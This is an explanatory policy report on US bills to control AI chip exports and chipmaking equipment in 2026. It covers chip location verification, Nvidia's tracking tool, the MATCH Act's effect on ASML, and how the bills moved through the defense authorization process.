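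| Stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to modify them | No study, and no order to require a kill switch | No study, and no order to require a kill switch |

Huizenga also drafted a version of the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the previous year's defense bill, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The text still contained a drafter's question about which records exporters would have to keep. The Chip Security Act did not become law that year.

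The text the committee approved in March 2026 required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only to the extent consistent with Commerce's recommendations, so the department would largely decide its own obligations. Huizenga said that the bill had benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical assistance.

The change to the reporting duty is harder to judge. The original version required a licence holder to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, but a company could avoid this duty by not looking for such information. Reports triggered by failed chip checks would catch more cases, but only if Commerce chose to require them.

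Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the deadlines are long for a fast-moving technology and that "periodic" audits could give a dishonest data center time to move chips before inspectors arrive. Both criticisms also apply to the June text. Commerce could address them in its rule by acting early and requiring visits at short notice, but the bill does not oblige it to.

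### How a signal's travel time limits a chip's location

Advanced AI chips contain a unique secret key with which they can prove their identity. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how a network of "landmark" servers, each at a known location, could use that key to check where a chip is. The check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number, and starts a clock.
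2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends back the reply.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. Because of the signature, another machine closer to the server cannot answer in the chip's place. No signal travels faster than light, and this one made the trip twice, so:

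maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 km in a second, or 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. It could still be in Malaysia, southern Vietnam or much of Indonesia.

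Real networks are slower than this. Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, cables rarely run straight, and the equipment along the route adds delay. The chip also takes time to sign its reply. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is.

| Round trip to Singapore | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance through fibre | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
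|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 milliseconds | 30 km | 20 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Not if the signal used only fibre |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

A chip in Singapore might take 30 milliseconds to answer because the network is congested. The server could not rule out Shenzhen, but it would have no evidence that the chip was there. It can repeat the check and use the fastest reply. A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, as long as the key is still secret and the server is honest. Because a slow reply proves very little, a rule that treated every slow reply as suspected smuggling would produce many false alarms, which is presumably why the June text gives companies time to investigate first.

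Several servers can narrow the area, because each one gives a circle on the map and the chip must be where the circles overlap. If a server in Bangkok got a reply from the same chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip would be within 600 km of Bangkok and so could not be in Singapore. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats combining these distance estimates as a separate technical challenge, and adds that users near the border of a restricted country may need unusually accurate checks.

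### Accuracy, cost and blind spots

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the method as relatively imprecise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light covers that distance and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so this accuracy requires a server close to the chip and very little delay along the way. It is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait, or to distinguish neighbouring data centers.

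The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, would cost less than $1 million to develop, and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In its October quarter, Nvidia took in $12.5 million about every 15 minutes. The estimates do not include the time that customers and BIS would spend on chips that failed the check. A rudimentary prototype has worked on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those that companies and governments could introduce in about a year, which is also how long the bill allows.

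The main limitation of location verification is that it does not identify who is using a chip. A chip in a Malaysian data center returns the same response whether a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI company is renting it, so the method does not address remote access, for which BIS issued separate rules in November 2026. The chip must also be installed and connected to a network, so the method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. A chip that stops responding may have reached a smuggler, or it may be broken.

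Avellar and Grunewald warn that a capable adversary could also falsify the result by distorting the timing or compromising the landmark servers. They suggest a central register of where each chip belongs and a denser network of servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. They still rate the method's effectiveness as high, equal to that of on-site inspections and above that of video inspections. They argue that a check can be useful even if it can be evaded, because it makes smuggling more expensive.

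Inspectors can be deceived too. In 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replicas in place of servers that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using signals as the routine check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. That would also save BIS staff time. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully close its resource gap.

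### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, a monitoring tool that lets customers track the performance of their chips across data centers. It can also indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool assesses location from server operating data and communication delays.

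At first customers could choose whether to install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data center chips.

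Nvidia did not announce a start date, a list of chips or a penalty for companies that refuse. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia also said that only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support the signed identity check the tool relies on. If so, the tool cannot securely verify the A100s, H100s and H200s in the 2025 smuggling cases, or the H200s that the government licensed for China. The H100 prototype suggests that an update could bring some form of location check to at least some older chips. Without such an update, BIS would have to rely on audits and company records for those chips.

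### The dispute over built-in controls

Nvidia has publicly objected mainly to controls that go further than locating chips. In August 2025 it responded to suggestions that exported chips should have kill switches, which would let someone disable them remotely. Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", in a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that hackers would find and use any backdoor, meaning a hidden way into a system.

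The company also had a commercial reason to be emphatic, since foreign customers who believe that Washington can locate or disable a chip have reason to buy from someone else, even if they are wrong. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions.

The original bill gave some basis for the worry about kill switches, since it required Commerce to study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The sponsors removed that study and added a clause stating that the act does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area), physical changes to hardware for location verification, or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The clause does not ban such controls,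 and the June text leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact, so a future administration could still try to impose them under existing export law.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* applies the security objection to location verification itself. It compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that let officials listen in. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the chip, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

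The comparison with the Clipper chip is a stronger argument against a kill switch than against a location check. The Clipper chip gave a third party access to the content of conversations. Timing a chip's signed reply lets a server estimate roughly where the chip is, but not read the customer's data or turn the chip off. Location checks still carry some risk, because the chip needs software that answers outside messages, and that software can have flaws. A government record of every chip's location and user would also be a target for spies. The bill directs Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it considers stronger mechanisms.

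The industry has also questioned whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private was "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. As a sponsor of the bill, Foster has an interest in the outcome, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes his account more believable. The technology remains unproven against someone who is trying to defeat it.

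Supporters can also answer concerns about competitiveness by pointing to the June text, which calls for Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. A customer who accepted location checks might then get chips sooner or have more to choose from. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Nvidia's tool if that helped its customers get approval. He also worried that the new US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

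Nvidia decides which customers must take part in its own program and what happens to those who refuse. The bill would give those decisions to Commerce, make a breach a violation of export law, and hold competitors such as AMD to the same requirements.

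## The MATCH Act and the machines that make chips

A Chinese company that cannot buy or smuggle Nvidia's chips can turn to a Chinese manufacturer, and neither the AI OVERWATCH Act nor the Chip Security Act would prevent that. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would restrict the machines that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips. Most of these machines come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and Washington already controls the American ones. The bill would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt the same restrictions, and would have Washington impose them if those governments did not.

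### Lithography and what China can buy

A silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps in a chip factory. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines deposit thin layers of material, etch parts of them away and inspect the result. The Dutch company ASML is the largest maker of lithography machines, ahead of Nikon and Canon of Japan. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply much of the other equipment, as does Tokyo Electron of Japan.

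The narrowest lines a machine can print in one exposure depend on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics can gather:

smallest line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The factor k depends on the manufacturing process. For densely packed lines it cannot fall below 0.25, which gives these limits:

| Type of machine | Wavelength (nanometers) | Numerical aperture | Smallest line width in one exposure (nanometers) |
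|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV), dry | 193 | 0.93 | about 52 |
| DUV, immersion | 193 | 1.35 | about 36 |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 | 0.33 | about 10 |

An immersion machine keeps a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which makes the larger aperture possible. Chinese engineers get below its 36-nanometer limit by exposing the wafer several times, with part of the pattern each time. Two exposures can bring the limit down to about 18 nanometers. Each extra exposure takes time, and the machine has to place every pattern precisely over the last one, an accuracy engineers call overlay. The method costs more and yields fewer working chips, but Huawei's Ascend AI chips depend on it, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

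ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019 under heavy American pressure. It has required licences for some immersion DUV machines since 2023, but Chinese manufacturers still bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. IO+ reports that more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories.

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Representative Brian Mast said that without such tools "China can't make their own chips". That overstates what a ban on new sales could do, because China already has many of these machines. The bill therefore also covers maintenance.

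### Sponsors and versions

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the House's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on April 2 with five other Republicans and five Democrats. The Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on April 13, sponsored by Republicans Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Jim Risch of Idaho and Democrats Andy Kim of New Jersey and Chuck Schumer of New York.

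Baumgartner then offered the committee a softer version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The committee approved the amended bill on April 22 by 36 votes to 8, according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act*. Only two members had opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, and none had opposed the Chip Security Act.

| | House bill, April 2 | Senate bill, April 13 | Baumgartner's substitute, April 22 |
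|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US rules | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Treatment of licence applications for sales | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | Denial | Denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

In June Baumgartner filed the MATCH Act as an amendment to the House's defense bill. Its final form was still under negotiation in December.

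### The machines and factories covered

All three texts cover any chipmaking machine or component that China and the other countries of concern do not make in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. This applies whether or not the equipment is useful for making AI chips.

The Senate bill defines both parts of the test. A Chinese machine is comparable if chipmakers outside the countries of concern would use it as readily as the leading product. Volume is sufficient if it meets 75% of demand from the countries of concern. For example, if factories in those countries need 100 etching machines of some type, that type would fall outside the general test if Chinese companies could supply 80 comparable ones, but would stay under control if they could supply only 70. Both April bills apply the test as of the day the bill becomes law, so later Chinese progress would not change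 the result. The substitute has no such date, which would let the list shrink as China catches up.

The April bills also name some equipment, including every immersion DUV machine. The substitute instead refers to entries on the US control list. It drops one condition from the lithography entry, apparently the one on overlay, so it should cover much the same immersion machines.

A second set of controls depends on the buyer. It covers advanced-chip plants in countries of concern, all plants of certain Chinese chipmakers, and every Chinese manufacturer of chipmaking equipment. The April bills single out five chipmakers, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* noted. They name Huawei and Hua Hong, and they include SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC by referring to an earlier defense act. The substitute no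 longer names Huawei and Hua Hong, although the controls would still cover their advanced plants. It also drops a clause that extended the controls to any company with a joint venture or research agreement with a listed one.

The MATCH Act would exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's memory factory in Xi'an, as long as their ownership did not change.

### Servicing and parts

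Lithography machines need regular calibration, spare parts and software updates. The bill counts all of this as servicing, along with installation, training and remote troubleshooting. Under the April bills, the US government would refuse every licence to service equipment in a covered Chinese factory. The substitute requires a licence but does not directly state how officials should treat applications. A later reporting clause suggests the same presumption of denial as for sales.

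The ban on servicing could have the fastest effect of any part of the bill. A ban on sales limits how many machines China can add, while a servicing ban would gradually make the machines it already has less accurate and less reliable. Critics cited by IO+ doubt that it would stop China, because Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the machines. They could probably replace simpler parts that way, but precision optics and light sources would be harder to copy, and the chipmakers couldn't use a machine while it was taken apart.

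### The deadline for allied governments

If the substitute became law on December 31, 2026, American diplomats would have to start talks immediately, and the agencies would have to identify the machines and factories that warrant control by March 31, 2027. By August 28, the agencies would either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had matched the US rules or send a list of those that had not. They could extend that deadline once, to October 27, if an ally was taking concrete and verifiable steps. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to equipment from the countries on the list.

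Commerce could lift the controls once a country matched them, and would have 60 days to restore them if it found the country had weakened its rules. The Senate bill puts more weight on diplomacy. It calls a negotiated agreement, with positive incentives, the most sustainable path, and would require officials to certify for each holdout that talks had failed.

The House texts treat servicing differently from sales. If any ally did not comply, Commerce would have to require licences for servicing at all covered Chinese factories, even on machines from countries that had complied. Read literally, the texts could require ASML's engineers to get American licences because Japan had refused, even if the Netherlands had adopted every rule.

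The longer deadline gives allies time to change their laws, but it also gives Chinese factories up to ten months to stockpile machines and parts. The substitute acknowledges this risk and would require officials who want the extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

### How US law applies to a Dutch machine

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already apply to some goods that foreign companies make abroad. A foreign product bound for China normally falls under the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. Under the foreign direct product rule, the regulations also cover certain goods made with American technology or software, or in plants that depend on them.

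The MATCH Act would widen both routes by reducing the content threshold to zero and adding foreign products that contain chips presumably designed or made with American technology. If ASML sold a machine for $60 million with $6 million of controlled American parts, the American share would be 10%, which is below the normal threshold. Under the bill, a single controlled part would be enough for US controls to apply. The clause on chips would reach even further, because modern machines contain many chips and most chip designers use American software.

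The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this kind of power in December 2024, when it extended the direct product rule to foreign chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and other partners. The substitute lists removing such exemptions as one method Commerce could use.

Commerce could also restrict the supply of parts. ASML's DUV light sources come from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, so American officials could block their export for use in machines bound for China. The substitute directs the agencies to consider such light sources, along with optics and lasers. It would also have BIS write to the heads of foreign equipment makers to explain the new controls and the penalties, which under the 2018 export control act can include up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations.

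### American companies and equal rules

American equipment makers have long complained that US controls are stricter than those of US allies. When Applied Materials or Lam Research has to turn down a Chinese order, a foreign competitor may be able to supply the factory instead. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* includes a statement that this "puts American companies last". It also says that China uses front companies to get around restrictions on named buyers, which is an argument for restricting sales of some machines to the whole country. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, also wants American and allied toolmakers to compete on an equal footing.

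The substitute includes two protections for the American companies. It would bar Commerce from using the extension in ways that harm their technological lead over allied competitors. Under another clause, the act does not direct officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies have not matched in practice.

But equal rules would not bring back lost sales. Under the same 240-day deadline, Commerce would have to extend its controls on American machines, so the American companies could lose more business in China too. They would have some assurance, though, that Dutch and Japanese rivals could not take that business.

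### ASML and the allied governments

ASML has repeatedly called the bill a bad idea and argues that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), which relays a Digitimes report. China accounts for about a fifth of the company's sales. IO+ reports that the service revenue usually cited as at risk is $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, but that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be exposed.

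Representative John Moolenaar, a cosponsor, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out of the market anyway. ASML's argument is plausible, because a Chinese factory that cannot buy a Dutch machine has a strong reason to help a Chinese supplier improve. But the bill would also deny Chinese equipment makers American and allied components, and its effect depends largely on how many of those components they can already replace.

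Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, has led his government's opposition to the bill. He was in Washington for talks on it in June, according to *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026). *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that he told parliament on November 26 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML could be unable to do business in China at all. But the exemption for foreign-owned plants suggests that some sales would continue.

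Sjoerdsma's objection that the bill is too broad has more support in the text. He said it covers technology that cannot make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). The general test does not depend on what a machine produces, and the controls on listed companies also apply to their older factories. Supporters can answer that a company could move a machine from an old plant to an advanced one. Sjoerdsma also promised to try to stop the act from taking effect even if Congress passed it.

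Japan has restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment under its own law since 2023. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose sales in China, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

Companies could also face conflicting laws. According to IO+, decrees that China issued in 2026 allow it to severely punish foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. If ASML stopped servicing a Chinese customer's machines on Washington's orders, China could punish it, and if it continued, the United States could. China's embassy condemned the three chip bills in July.

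### Why the allegations against Huang helped this bill

Nvidia designs chips and does not sell the machines that make them. It had a reputation as the biggest opponent of the other two bills, but it might benefit from the MATCH Act, because Huawei competes with Nvidia for Chinese customers and needs the restricted machines to make chips.

The connection was largely political. All three bills were already in the same package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill when the news about Huang broke in November. On November 9, Senators Warren and Banks called on Congress to pass "key bills like the AI Overwatch Act" to cut off China's routes to advanced chips, The Straits Times reported. Support for that aim helped the whole package, including the part unrelated to Nvidia's conduct. American Compass, a conservative think tank, published a letter asking House leaders to keep all three measures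 in the final defense bill.

There is also a policy reason to treat chip and equipment controls together. How quickly Chinese chipmakers could take over Nvidia's customers depends heavily on their chipmaking equipment. If Congress restricted Nvidia's sales but not equipment sales, Chinese chipmakers would gain customers while they could still buy the machines to serve them.

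## How the three bills reached the defense bill, July to October 2026

By the end of April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved all three chip bills, but most bills that leave a committee never get a vote in the full chamber. So the sponsors tried to attach theirs to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, and members who would not make time for a separate chip bill will often vote for chip controls in a bill that also raises military pay. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, called the 2025 bill "the last train leaving the station in 2025" in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025).

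Attaching a bill to the NDAA also gives it some protection against a veto, because a president who dislikes one provision has to reject the whole defense bill to stop it. That matters for a bill that would limit the president's power over exports. Trump vetoed the NDAA in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

### How a measure gets into the final text

Each chamber's armed services committee writes its own defense bill. In the House, the Rules Committee, which works closely with the majority's leaders, decides which amendments the full House may vote on. In the Senate, the leaders of the Armed Services Committee gather amendments that both parties can accept into a manager's amendment, which the Senate can adopt in a single vote. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes the 2025 manager's amendment as a package of noncontroversial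 amendments.

Both chambers must then pass identical text. In recent years, the chairs and ranking members of the two armed services committees have usually settled the differences in private talks, rather than through a formal conference committee of members from each chamber. The four in 2026 were Roger Wicker and Jack Reed in the Senate and Mike Rogers and Adam Smith in the House. The leaders of each chamber settle what these four cannot. Members then vote on the compromise with little or no chance to amend it, so a measure the negotiators drop normally fails for that year.

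Export controls fall outside the armed services committees' jurisdiction. By custom, the defense bill's negotiators consult the chair and ranking member of the committee that normally handles a subject in each chamber, and an objection from any of them can keep a provision out. For the chip bills, those committees are House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. Three of their four leaders, Mast, Meeks and Warren, had sponsored or cosponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act. The fourth, Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, was not among the bill's original sponsors.

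Jurisdiction can also stop an amendment much earlier. When the House Armed Services Committee worked through about 900 amendments in 14 hours on June 4, 2026, it ruled many Democratic proposals out of order, typically for jurisdictional reasons, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). AI measures that concern the military itself have an easier route. For example, the previous year's NDAA required the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

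### The precedent of the GAIN AI Act

Banks had tried the same approach in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before selling advanced chips to China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Wicker put the act in his manager's amendment. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Republican senators to take it out, according to *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin. They left it in, and the Senate passed the defense bill on October 9 by 77 votes to 20.

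The House had passed its own version a month earlier without the GAIN AI Act. It also omitted the Chip Security Act, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi had proposed a measure similar to the GAIN AI Act, but it never got a floor vote, according to Mondaq. Because only the Senate bill contained the GAIN AI Act, negotiators had to decide whether to include it in the final bill.

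*Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reported that Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the measure, while Microsoft supported it. Large cloud companies stood to gain because they would have been ahead of Chinese buyers for scarce chips. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that a revised version added licence exemptions for "trusted" entities, that Amazon and Microsoft received the changes well, and that the White House was moving to block the bill.

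On December 3, 2025, Huang told reporters outside Speaker Mike Johnson's office in Washington that he was there to "answer questions about AI". Bloomberg reported that day that negotiators had left the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill. Transport Topics carried the story as *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, which called the omission a major win for the company. The House Armed Services Committee released the compromise text on the evening of December 7, and Trump announced the next day that he would allow H200 sales to China.

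Nvidia's influence is hard to separate from the White House's. Lawfare attributes the decision to lobbying by both, and Republican negotiators had reason to listen to a Republican president whatever Nvidia wanted. But White House support was not always enough, as the negotiators also left out a Trump-backed proposal to override state AI laws, according to MeriTalk. Both measures were contested and came from outside the armed services committees, which may have hurt them as much as any lobbying.

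Senator Jim Banks's office says that the administration incorporated the GAIN AI Act's core principles into the January 2026 rule on H200 sales.

### Banks's announcement and the two votes of July 2026

On July 14, 2026, Banks's office announced that he had secured the AI OVERWATCH Act's inclusion in the fiscal year 2027 NDAA. The act was in the manager's amendment, along with the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, according to a news report that Banks's office republished the next day. The report described this as a sign of broad support among senior senators and suggested that the administration might now have to state its views on the bills, which it had not yet done publicly.

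The Senate could not adopt the manager's amendment until it took up the defense bill, and a motion to do so failed on the day of Banks's announcement. The vote was 50 to 46 in favor, but the motion needed 60 votes. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war with Iran, which had begun on February 28 with American and Israeli strikes. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said the defense bill could not become a "permission slip" for recklessness there. Schumer was also a sponsor of the MATCH Act, which was supposed to pass as part of the bill he was blocking.

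On June 30 a group of House Republicans held up the defense bill to demand stronger action on the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification requirements. Republican leaders had planned to attach the act to the defense bill after the House passed it, but the group suspected the Senate would remove it. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until the act reached him, but Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes to pass it.

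On July 22 the House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Two members switching sides would have defeated it. The Armed Services Committee had approved the bill 44 to 12 in June, and the previous year's defense bill had passed the House 231 to 196. Democrats voted overwhelmingly against this year's bill, again mainly over Iran. Smith, the committee's ranking member, argued that supporting anything on defense now meant supporting the war.

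The chip bills had support from both parties, but their sponsors had chosen the defense bill to carry them, and a dispute over Iran or voter identification could delay or sink that bill even though neither issue had much to do with chips.

### Where each bill stood in October

Reports that the bills were "in" the defense bill referred to the Senate manager's amendment. The sponsors had filed amendments in the House in June, but filing an amendment is only a request for the Rules Committee to allow a vote. The House-passed bill apparently contained none of the three. In August, conservative groups wrote to House leaders asking that the final text include the measures, and they cited only the Senate package as containing them.

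| Bill | House Foreign Affairs Committee vote | Sponsor of the House amendment filed in June | Reported version in the Senate manager's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 42 to 2 | Mast | Ban on the strongest chips cut to 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | 42 to 0 | Huizenga | Included |
| MATCH Act | 36 to 8 | Baumgartner | Stronger than the House committee's text |

The full Senate had still not passed a defense bill by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), by Cooper and Burke of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, therefore compares the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The two chambers had nevertheless begun to reconcile their texts. Congress had finished earlier defense bills, including the one for fiscal year 2025, without the Senate first passing its own.

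In such years the manager's amendment can serve as an informal guide to what the Senate wants. Business groups treated it that way in 2026. On October 6 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) urged the four armed services leaders to support a provision on organized retail crime that was also in the amendment. The chip bills were therefore part of the negotiations, but they had less formal backing than the GAIN AI Act had a year earlier, when the Senate passed a defense bill containing it. The GAIN AI Act was still dropped during negotiations.

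### The lobbying on both sides

The technology industry opposed all three bills, and the Information Technology Industry Council argued against them. Nvidia had the most to lose from the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which would have applied the same rules to its competitor AMD's data center chips. Equipment makers had more at stake in the MATCH Act.

Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying was modest for a company of its size. It reported $1.25 million for the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. Meta spent nearly $6 million in the same period and Microsoft about $3 million. Nvidia had reported $1.46 million for the last quarter of 2025, when Congress was deciding on the GAIN AI Act. That filing listed the Chip Security Act and the defense bill among its subjects, according to the data site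 Quiver Quantitative. Companies report a total and a list of issues, so the filings do not show how much they spent on any one bill.

They also leave out much of what trade groups do. In December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported on a campaign of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. According to CBS, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a longtime board member. Its sources also said he spoke with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. A lawyer's direct access to the secretary whose department issues the licences could matter more than a large advertising or lobbying budget.

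Supporters of the bills also spent money on lobbying. The AI company Anthropic, whose chief executive has publicly argued for strict chip controls, reported spending a record $1.97 million in the second quarter, more than Nvidia. Its main lobbying subjects included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists met with members of both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

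Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI's combined lobbying spending rose again over the summer. It reached about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to only $4.4 million, so the two groups must count differently. Congress was also considering many other AI bills at the time, so the increase is weak evidence of a fight over chips in particular.

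Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had backed the GAIN AI Act, endorsed all three bills, as Rocco noted in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. On August 27, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation sent their letter to Johnson and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. They told the two Republicans that selling China the chips and tools it needed to challenge American dominance was "dangerous and shortsighted". Writing to House leaders made sense because the GAIN AI Act had failed to get a vote in the House. Because the letter came from groups on the right, it also made it somewhat easier for Republicans to disagree with the administration.

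### How likely passage looked before November

Chalfant reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026) that the White House opposed the bills by the time of that letter, and that passing them might not be easy. The White House and industry had also both opposed the GAIN AI Act before it was removed. The defense bill was also in more trouble than in 2025. It had passed the House by only four votes and had not won the 60 votes it needed to reach the Senate floor.

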